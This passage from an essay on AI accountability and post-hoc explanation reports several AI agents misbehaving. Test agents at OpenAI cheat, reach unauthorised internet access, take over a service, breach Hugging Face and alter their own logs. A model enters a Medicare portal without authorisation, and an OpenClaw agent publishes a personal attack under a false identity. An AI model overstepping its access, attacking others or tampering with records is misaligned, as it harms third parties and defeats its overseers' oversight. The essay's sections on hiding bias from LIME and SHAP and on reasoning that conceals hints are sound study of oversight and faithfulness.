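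The agents' reasons don't show whether any person was at fault. To determine that, an investigator has to look at how OpenAI trained the models and what its staff did when they saw signs of trouble. METR's agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation of the incident. Most of the evidence about earlier human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI.

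According to OpenAI, its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems outside their tasks, which made them more likely to do so again. It discovered from later reviews that such behaviour had become more common during training. The tests also included exercises that may have been impossible, since none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. The report describes several warnings before the attack:

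- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders connected the activity to a test of the same kind. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had identified and resumed the tests on 7 July.

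People could have intervened, in the sense that the agents worked for days and OpenAI had the power to stop the tests. But its staff did not know about the attack while it was happening. An alert on 19 July led them to it, and they stopped the tests soon afterwards. This was not an advisory system, because the agents could act without anyone's approval, but they were slow enough for people to stop, unlike the model in version B. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The staff were therefore unaware of the attack partly because of what the company had chosen to monitor.

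Tracing could plausibly end at the decision of 27 June. The on-call staff had a say in whether the test continued, and they knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. They could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but they might have foreseen that the agents would escape the test environment, which would have been reason enough to stop. Whether they were at fault depends on what else they knew, how common such alerts were, and whether anyone had told them what the other team saw in May.

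The problem of many hands arises here too. OpenAI says that when it was fixing the weaknesses in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. The warnings had reached the company, but perhaps no single person knew about all of them. If so, whoever approved the restart may be less at fault than those who should have made sure such reports reached the right people.

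Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI more cautiously acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That statement is consistent with everyone having acted reasonably at the time, but a company might also write it if someone had been careless.

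Outsiders can't yet settle the matter as well as they could after the Tempe crash. The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the companies it investigates and has legal powers to obtain evidence, whereas METR depended on OpenAI for access and did not set out to confirm the company's account. METR wants a wider inquiry, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. To establish human fault, investigators would also have to find out what the people in charge of those runs knew at the time.

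## How faithful are explanations produced after the decision?

An engineer can trace a freeze to bad labels or a badly chosen threshold only if she has a true account of what the model did. A complete account of what a neural network did would be too long for anyone to read, so investigators rely on methods that approximate the model's behaviour or, if the system is a language model, on what it writes about its own reasoning.

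Suppose a student pays a deposit to a new landlord, and his bank's fraud model freezes his account. Two signals count against the payment: he has never paid this person before, and his home address is abroad. The model scores payments from 0 to 1 and freezes the account at 0.5 or above. A payment with neither signal scores 0.1, one with only a new payee scores 0.3, one with only a foreign address scores 0.4, and one with both scores 0.9.

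### Dividing the score among the signals

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this in four steps:

1. It describes the input as a set of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a message or the signals in a payment.
2. It makes many altered copies by removing parts at random, and runs the model on each copy.
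3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results, in which each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and keeps only a few parts.

Those amounts are the explanation. If f is the model, z is an altered copy of the input x, and π is the weight given to that copy, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

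where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The student's payment has only four versions, so we can work out the formula by hand. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting formula adds 0.35 for the new payee and 0.45 for the foreign address. If we instead give the original a weight of 1, each copy with one signal removed a weight of ½, and the copy with neither signal a weight of ¼, the amounts become 0.4 and 0.5. The bank's model doesn't determine which weights are right. With any weights, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each signal can't match all four scores, because the two signals together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

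Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and that if the model is complicated even close to the input, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully there. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result. When there are too many versions of the input to try them all, LIME tries a random sample, so chance also affects the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

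Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights are a matter of rough judgment. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. We add the signals one at a time, in every possible order, and average the amount by which each one raises the score:

- If the new payee comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, and the foreign address then raises it to 0.9. They add 0.2 and 0.6.
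- If the foreign address comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, and the new payee then raises it to 0.9. They add 0.3 and 0.5.

The new payee's share is 0.35, the average of 0.2 and 0.5, and the foreign address's share is 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3. The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9.

In general, if F is the set of all signals and v(S) is the score when only the signals in S are present, the share of signal i is

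$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the signals in S, and no others, come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the output, an absent signal gets nothing, and a signal's share never falls when the model changes so that the signal contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

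That makes the Shapley value a principled way to divide a score, but the software usually has to estimate it. The fraud model's 200 facts, for example, form more than 10⁶⁰ combinations. Most models also can't run with a fact missing, so SHAP fills in values typical of other customers, often assuming that the facts are independent of one another. It may therefore run the model on customers who could not exist, such as one with a foreign address and a local postcode.

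### What would have prevented the freeze?

The student could instead get a counterfactual explanation, like Herbert's about the bribe to Yale. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define a counterfactual as the input x′ closest to the original x that gets a different result:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

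Somebody has to choose d, the measure of distance. If removing either signal counts as an equally small change, the student's freeze has two counterfactual explanations. Either change would have prevented the freeze, since the score would have been 0.4 without the new payee and 0.3 without the foreign address.

The two methods suggest different faults. The attribution gives the foreign address the larger share, so a reader will probably ask why the developer let the model count so heavily against people from abroad. The counterfactuals show that neither signal was enough on its own, so a reader of those is more likely to ask whether anyone tested the combination, which is common among foreign students looking for housing.

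The bank could also tell the student only that his payment would have gone through if he had paid this person before. That is true, but it makes the freeze look like a result of his own choice, even though he could hardly rent a room without paying a new landlord. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that post-hoc explanations can give people a false impression of control over decisions about them. They think designers could use their control over what the explanations contain to shift blame onto the people affected.

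An attribution can also fit two models that would support quite different accusations. Suppose the bank had instead used a model in which each signal always adds the same amount:

| Signals present | Bank's model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| New payee only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Foreign address only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SHAP gives the same shares for both models, 0.35 and 0.45. But the additive model freezes the account of anyone with a foreign address, even when they pay someone they have paid for years. That would be a much more serious complaint against the developer, but the shares can't show whether a model does this. The counterfactuals can, because under the additive model the student's account would have stayed frozen at 0.55 even if he had paid someone familiar.

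Counterfactuals also don't show how close the bank came to freezing accounts because of a foreign address alone. The student's counterfactual would be the same whether a foreign address alone scored 0.49 or 0.01.

### Explanations that hide a bias

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could control what these methods report. LIME and SHAP test the model on altered copies of a record, which often look unlike any real record. The developer trains a detector to tell real records from altered ones, and the model then applies a biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to altered ones. Because LIME and SHAP learn mostly from altered records, they describe the harmless rule.

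In one test, Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Their biased rule gave one result to African American defendants and the opposite result to everyone else. The harmless rule used a decoy, an invented feature with no connection to race. LIME ranked the decoy as the most important feature for every defendant in the test set, although race alone had determined the results. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack still removed race from first place for 84 per cent of defendants, or 67 per cent when the harmless rule used two decoys. The model designed to fool SHAP also followed the biased rule less consistently, in only 91 per cent of cases.

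Researchers have since looked for defences, including one that *SHLIME* (2025) proposes. The original experiment shows that a developer could disguise a model's bias, but not that any company has done so. The disguise works only on the explanations, so anyone who counted the model's results by race would have seen the bias immediately. A subtler bias could be harder to find this way.

An investigator therefore has good reason to run her own tests on real records when a company with something to lose supplies the explanation. If she finds a detector of this kind in the code, that is strong evidence of fault, because nobody is likely to build one by accident.

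### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences, but the explanation can misdescribe how the model produced that output. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

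Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, its false explanation is not an attempt to deceive. People also misreport their own reasons, but a developer can check a model's explanation by looking at its internal computation.

Methods for checking a model's explanation against its internal computation are still limited. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours to analyse. On harder problems, the researchers found that the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation they could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes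 worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for hidden influences of this sort on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. That text is not strictly a post-hoc explanation, since it comes before the answer, but a company can save it and produce it later as one. Young (2026), who repeated the design in *Lie to Me*, describes how it works:

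1. The researcher puts a multiple-choice question to the model and records the answer.
2. She asks again with a hint that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a professor believes it is correct.
3. If the model switches to that option, she counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. She then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

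Young tested 12 newer and older models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' rates of disclosing the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader standard of disclosure, and thinks the model may also have changed.

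The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. When one language model judged the transcripts, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent, but it was 82.6 per cent when Young searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For hints about a professor's opinion, the two figures were 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then defend the answer on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as disclosure, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know what produced the answer.

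Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that a user would see. Using a rough keyword count, he found that the hint was acknowledged in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, but final answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave most things out. A customer who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint, even if the bank has a record of it.

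Hints are an artificial test, since a fraud system would seldom receive one. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. In some cases, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and defended it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

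### Can people predict a model from its explanations?

These explanations can still be useful despite a low disclosure rate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging faithfulness instead by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer about a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

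Explanations improved observers' predictions for all 18 models. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as the share of errors that the explanations removed. If observers are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, or 30 per cent. The actual reductions ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

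But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, every observer who read the explanation made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Its explanation would have persuaded most readers that sex played no part in the decision.

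This example is atypical. When models predicted people's income, changing a person's education made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex or race did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated information, and are not concealing prejudice.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested models on their own counterfactuals. They asked each model to change a text just enough to reverse its own verdict, for example on whether a film review was favourable, then gave it the altered text to see whether the verdict changed. Larger models succeeded much more often, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The models tested were older ones with up to about 70 billion parameters, and Mayne and colleagues find no clear advantage for size among the leading commercial models.

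Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to identify the key evidence for its verdict before making the change. The edits then matched more closely what people had marked as important, but they changed the verdict less often. The explanations had therefore become more convincing to a human reader and less faithful to the model. A bank that chose between methods by asking customers which explanation was most sensible could easily pick a less faithful method without knowing it.

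### Logs and replay

A log records what a system did, and a replay runs the system again on the same input. Neither has to describe any reasoning. For the student's freeze, a useful log would contain the time, all the facts the model received, the version of the model, the score and the threshold. An investigator could then establish, for example, that version 12 scored the payment at 0.9 when the threshold was 0.5. If the bank has kept a copy of that version, she can run it again to confirm the score. If the model keeps learning from live payments and the bank saves only the latest version, she may get a different score and be unable to tell why.

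A log doesn't show why the model gave that score, but replay lets her check an explanation against the model's behaviour by changing one fact at a time. She could run all four versions of the student's payment in a few seconds and learn that the bank's model is not the additive one. She would still need the training data and the records of the people who prepared it to learn why the model treats the combination as suspicious.

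Replay can show why a system acted if people wrote its rules. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built such a system to schedule hospital nurses. It follows twenty written policies and incurs a penalty for each one it breaks. For example, the penalty is 6 points for leaving a shift one nurse short and 3 for separating a nurse's days off. If someone asks why a nurse is working on a certain day, the program makes a new schedule in which she is not, and reports which policies that would break. This explanation is faithful because the system uses the same penalties to choose its schedules. The fraud model has no such list of policies to use in a replay.

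Logs can also be incomplete or false. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that some agents had altered their own records. But protecting a log from changes is usually easier than showing that an explanation is faithful.

### When is an approximate explanation good enough?

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right 94 per cent of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The developers could see that the program would fail elsewhere and that they should remove such words. They did not need LIME's numbers to be exact, and could confirm the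 problem by retraining the program and testing it again.

An explanation that is a poor guide to a particular decision can still be useful evidence about a system's training. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained language models on examples that justified breaking norms of fairness, and found that the models then gave more self-interested reasons for their choices. They recommend keeping such rationales for auditors, even though the rationales may be post hoc. The researchers could link the reasons to the training because they had trained otherwise similar models on different examples. An investigator with a single rationale from a single model would have much weaker evidence.

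Approximate explanations are good enough to tell an investigator where to look first. If 7 in every 100 explanations are badly misleading, a developer who reads a hundred of them to find a common problem will probably still find it, as long as the misleading ones don't all mislead in the same way. But when a manager faces dismissal because of one explanation, nobody can tell from reading it whether it is one of the misleading ones.

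To support an accusation, an explanation has to be faithful about the fact that connects the harm to what the accused did. It doesn't have to describe the rest of the model. It should also be reliable enough to rule out other accounts in which someone else, or no one, is at fault. How sure we need to be depends on what will happen to the accused. A plausible attribution may justify asking the developer for its test records, but it would be unfair to punish anyone on that basis.

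If the student blames the manager for setting the threshold too low, the log alone is enough to answer him, because his payment scored 0.9 and the model would have frozen the account even at a threshold of 0.8. If he accuses the developer of building a model that freezes accounts for a foreign address alone, the SHAP shares can't show whether he is right, but a replay can, because the score with only that signal is 0.4. If he complains that nobody checked how the model treats foreign students who pay a new landlord, the four scores show that there was something to find, but he would still need the developer's test records to show that nobody had checked.

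## Can a person owe an answer for a harm without being at fault?

An investigation can end with good evidence that nobody was at fault. Suppose the engineer who investigated the pharmacy freeze found only an unlucky coincidence of five facts. The customer still went home without her medicine, and she may feel that somebody at the bank owes her more than a list of the facts that raised her score.

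Coeckelbergh gives a reason to take that feeling seriously. He points out that a judge who follows a system's advice is responsible *to* someone as well as *for* something. An explanation can help her know what she is doing, but a defendant can also rightly ask her why he got a longer sentence, and if she has no reply, she has failed him. On this view, a technical explanation is valuable mainly because it helps people answer those they have affected. The judge doesn't have to recount everything that contributed to the decision, only what those people want and need to know, which developers could find out by asking them.

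He doubts that this can work everywhere. In high-frequency trading and some military uses, decisions are too fast and too numerous for anyone to give reasons, "since the 'Why?' always comes too late", and he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation there. But somebody can still answer the customer's "Why?" the next day, even though that is too late to save her evening. Volume seems the more serious obstacle, because a bank can reply to 90 customers a night, but nobody could justify several million trades one by one. Even then, people could ask the trading firm why it let a program make the trades.

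None of this settles whether someone who did nothing wrong owes an answer.

### The lorry driver

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that she can. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Williams used it to describe agent-regret, the particular sorrow of someone whose own action led to a disaster. Kiener uses it to describe a form of responsibility that he calls strict moral answerability. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if:

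1. she caused it or contributed to it, and
2. she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both conditions, even though he was sober and alert. He hit the child, and anyone who drives has to guard against hitting people. Kiener borrows the word "strict" from the law, where it means that fault is not required, but he is concerned with explanation and justification, not punishment or compensation.

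The child's parents can require the driver to acknowledge his part in the death, describe what happened from his side, tell them what precautions he took, and assure them that he respects other people's lives. When everyone knows that he drove carefully, Kiener thinks it may be enough to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Sometimes an apology is enough. His answer can be short and doesn't have to be a detailed or sophisticated report of the accident, which the parents may already have from the police. They are entitled to hear from him that he took care, even if they already know it, and a witness who gave them the same facts would not be answering for the death.

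In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener treats the case as a paradox, a set of claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. One way to set out the puzzle is this:

- The driver owes the parents an answer.
- A person owes such an answer only for what she is morally responsible for.
- Nobody is morally responsible for something she could neither foresee nor prevent.

Many philosophers accept the last claim and conclude that the driver is not responsible. Kiener holds that he is, despite his lack of fault.

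To show that the driver has this duty, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father had a reason to take his children to the beach today but didn't, he now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. He has this reason even if he was justified in staying at home.

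The lorry driver fits this principle less neatly than the father does, because he took every precaution he was obliged to take. Kiener replies that the driver failed in another sense, because he took the precautions to keep pedestrians safe and a pedestrian died. If he now called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents and add to the harm. Answering to them avoids this, so it is at least part of the next best thing.

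Much of the argument depends on whether the driver failed in that second sense. If his only reason was to drive carefully, he acted on it fully, so nothing remains of it under Gardner's principle. If he also had a reason not to hit anyone, he fell short of it, however careful he was. The second description seems more natural, since people check their brakes to avoid hitting anyone. Kiener claims to offer the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not a proof. The parents can demand something of the driver that they can't demand of a passer-by who saw the accident. A simpler explanation, that decency requires everybody to be kind to grieving parents, wouldn't account for this difference.

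Shoemaker rejects the conclusion. On his view, a person is answerable for something only if it reflects the quality of her judgment. It does so if she still endorses her reason for acting, or if it would make sense for her to decide differently in future. The driver never thought there was a reason to hit a pedestrian, and he has no grounds for changing how he drives, so Shoemaker says the driver is not answerable. Kiener's condition concerns what the driver caused, not the quality of his judgment.

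Shoemaker and Kiener may be asking different questions. Shoemaker asks what the accident reveals about the driver, and Kiener asks what the driver now owes. The death might reveal nothing bad about him and still leave him owing the parents an answer. Whether to call that obligation moral responsibility is partly a question about words, though Kiener insists that it is genuine moral responsibility.

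A more basic worry is that the driver had no opportunity to avoid the child's death. That is true of the moment when the child ran out, but he had many earlier chances to act on his duty to guard against accidents and make such a death less likely, by sleeping properly, servicing the lorry and slowing down near schools. A woman whom a sudden gust blows into a child on the pavement has no comparable chances, because she was not doing anything that called for precautions.

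### Who owes the customer an answer?

The bank's manager chose to let a program freeze accounts unchecked, and she had a duty to guard against cutting off honest customers. On Kiener's view, she owes the customer an answer even if she chose carefully, and so do the developer's engineers. An update to the customer's phone and a new card reader at the pharmacy were among the five facts that coincided. The companies that made them also contributed to the freeze, but they don't have to answer for it because they had no duty to guard against mistakes by a bank's fraud model. The night supervisor, who could not see or stop the freeze, contributed nothing to it and owes no answer either.

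Kiener also excludes anyone whose contribution never took effect. If the bank had a second program ready to freeze the account in case the first one let the payment through, the second program's builders would not be answerable for this freeze.

For Kiener, however, even a small contribution is enough to make a person answerable. In one of his examples, Carol designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but its software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for all of it. On his view, both would remain answerable even if a hundred more people had contributed. He thinks a person either is answerable or isn't, although a larger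 contribution can strengthen her obligation to answer and make it right to approach her first.

He therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. But nobody can hold every engineer, tester, regulator and user answerable for each failure, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. This problem looks manageable in the bank's case. The customer doesn't need to hear from all forty people involved, only from somebody who can speak for their choices. If the manager made the most important choice, it is not arbitrary to start with her.

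The manager could give this answer without the bank's letter. She could say that the bank lets a program freeze accounts at night because thieves empty them within minutes, that the bank tested the program and knew some honest customers would suffer, and that it is sorry this customer was one of them. She doesn't need to know how the network produced the score to say this. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would not include this justification, because the reasons are the bank's and have to come from someone who can speak for the bank.

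The letter doesn't make the manager answerable either. She would owe the customer the same answer if a burst pipe had destroyed the records, though she could give only a poor one. She can't honestly say that the failure was beyond her control until somebody has looked into it, and without records she might have to admit that she will never know.

### Taking responsibility afterwards

People can also accept responsibility without being asked. Champagne and Tonkens suggested that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blame implies fault. If the commander took every care and the weapon still kills surrendering soldiers, her earlier declaration doesn't make it fitting to resent her, just as nobody becomes worthy of hatred by announcing that she is. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she made the declaration.

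In earlier work, Kiener argued that people who are suitably placed can instead make themselves answerable for harm from AI by declaring that they are. He compared this with making a promise, which creates a new obligation that the recipient can insist on or let go. Someone harmed by a machine has a similar interest. If the manager explains the freeze only out of kindness, she can stop whenever she likes, but if she owes the explanation, the customer has some control over what happens next. Kiener allows people to take on this obligation before or after the harm, provided they had some part in building or using the system. If a stranger claimed responsibility for the freeze, the customer might reasonably feel insulted.

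One objection is that saying "I hereby make myself responsible" can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now thinks that strict answerability helps to meet this objection, because the person who steps forward was already answerable. By stepping forward, she permits others to hold her answerable, which removes the injustice of singling her out from a group. This makes the power to take responsibility more believable but also more limited, since the customer already has a claim to an answer and the manager who volunteers only settles who will give it. If nobody volunteers, the claim may go unmet, so the bank would do well to make answering part of somebody's job.

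Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues for a similar duty using an example from family life. A child at dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. We would think less of them if they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and traces it to moral entanglement, a relationship in which it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. As parents shape their children, developers shape their systems by choosing the training data, setting the goals and deciding when training is complete. If an autonomous weapon kills a child, Goetze thinks its developers ought to take responsibility even though it may be impossible to show that any of them is to blame. They might apologise, offer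 compensation, explain what happened, change the system, or give up military work altogether.

Goetze also holds that the duty grows stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity. This is plausible for parents but odd for engineers. An engineer who thinks of herself mainly as a cellist would owe the customer less than a colleague who sees his job as central to who he is, even though they did the same work on the model. Kiener's account seems better here because it makes what they owe depend on what each of them contributed and had a duty to prevent.

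If developers owe something because nobody can tell where their agency ends, as Goetze's account holds, then a good enough post-hoc explanation might reduce what they owe by showing which parts of the behaviour came from their choices. Goetze could reply that the boundary is often vague, not just unknown, so no explanation would sharpen it. That is plausible for a neural network, whose behaviour depends both on the data people chose and on patterns that nobody picked out.

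### Adopting a decision after learning the facts

In the law of agency, which governs what one person does on another's behalf, a person's liability can depend on what she learns afterwards. Suppose a shop assistant with no authority to buy anything signs a contract for a van in the owner's name. The contract doesn't bind the owner, but if she hears of the purchase and adopts it, the law treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. Lawyers call this ratification, and it generally works only if she knew the material facts when she adopted the purchase. If she believed the van cost £10,000 but the price was £30,000, she can usually refuse to pay.

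Ratification is probably the closest an explanation comes to making someone responsible for an earlier decision. An owner generally can't ratify a purchase made on her behalf until she knows the price, so what she learns after the signature can determine whether she is able to ratify it. But the explanation only makes ratification possible. If she reads the whole contract and rejects it, she owes nothing, so her obligation comes from adopting the purchase.

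The bank's manager could do something similar. Suppose she reads the next morning that the model relied on the amount, the hour and the shop, and writes to the customer that the bank stands by the decision and would want the same result again. The customer can now ask her to justify that judgment, because she has made it her own. If she had written the letter without knowing what the model relied on, it would have shown little more than her loyalty to the bank.

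The comparison has limits. A legal system can treat a contract as authorised from the beginning because the law itself confers legal authority, but no declaration can make it true that the manager knew about the customer's payment at ten o'clock the night before. Endorsing the freeze may make her blameworthy for the endorsement, but not for having frozen the account. The bank also authorised its model in advance, so it has little need to ratify anything the model does within its task. Ratification would matter more when a system does something nobody asked it to do, but a company is then more likely to disown the act than to adopt it.

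### Is an answer enough?

Baum and colleagues hold that the victim of a wrong may need someone she can resent, and that an answer from a faultless person doesn't give her one. John Danaher describes a related problem in "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016). When people suffer harm, they tend to look for somebody who deserves punishment. As machines cause more of the harm, people will more often find nobody who does, and Danaher worries that they will punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

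Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. No one is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody considers that a gap. He argues that if people who contribute to a harm reliably answered for it, it would be unclear what further purpose blame would serve. He would still allow blame when the answers reveal a fault, but he doesn't think we should go looking for it.

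This reply is more convincing for a missed night's medicine than for a death. The parents of a child killed by a weapon may well want more than a respectful explanation, and it would be presumptuous to tell them they don't need more. But their need can't make anybody deserve blame, and if we acted as though it could, we would be choosing Danaher's scapegoats. Their need is a stronger reason to keep a person in the decision, which is how Baum and colleagues use it. If version B goes wrong and nobody is at fault, an answer and whatever compensation the bank owes may be the most that anyone there can honestly offer.

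Such an answer could also be too easy to give. If the bank only has to say that the failure was beyond its control, it could print that sentence on every letter. Kiener's account partly guards against this because the short answer is enough only when it is already clear that the person was not at fault. Otherwise, the person has to describe the precautions they took, which others can check.

### When nobody is able to answer

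Kiener assumes that the people who owe an answer are there to give it, but Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that sometimes nobody is. They define accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question and judge her, and she may face consequences. They say that no one can fill the answering role in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, however hard anyone tries. They identify 20 conditions that contribute to this, drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. At least two of these conditions fit version B, where the system acts faster than people can oversee it and a person with formal responsibility for it, such as the night supervisor, may have no authority to intervene.

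Nguyen and colleagues' main example involves OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that one such agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used an invented human identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in OpenClaw, but acknowledge that they may have found so many partly because they chose an unusually autonomous system.

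Someone may still have owed the volunteer an answer. The person who set the agent running had contributed to the attack and arguably had a duty to guard against it, but the volunteer couldn't find that person, much as someone who steps in chewing gum can't find whoever dropped it.

The general claim is also limited to arrangements that stay as they are. Nguyen and colleagues think that most of the 20 conditions could change if people introduced new rules, incentives or forms of liability. For example, a rule that every agent must carry its operator's name would have given the volunteer somebody to ask. Only a few conditions cannot be fixed, such as a machine's inability to experience punishment or remorse.

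In version B, the model acts too fast for anyone to supervise a particular freeze, but the manager can still explain afterwards why the bank accepted a system that nobody could supervise. If the bank sent the night supervisor to speak to the customer instead, the customer wouldn't get a proper answer. The supervisor could read out the letter and say she was sorry, but she didn't choose version B and can't change it, so she couldn't justify the choice as her own or promise that anything would be different.

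### OpenAI's testimony in Australia

On 6 October 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee to answer for something an AI agent had done without authorisation. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that in June, in an internal training and evaluation environment, OpenAI told a model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, without authorisation. It ran commands there, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

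The breach took place on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

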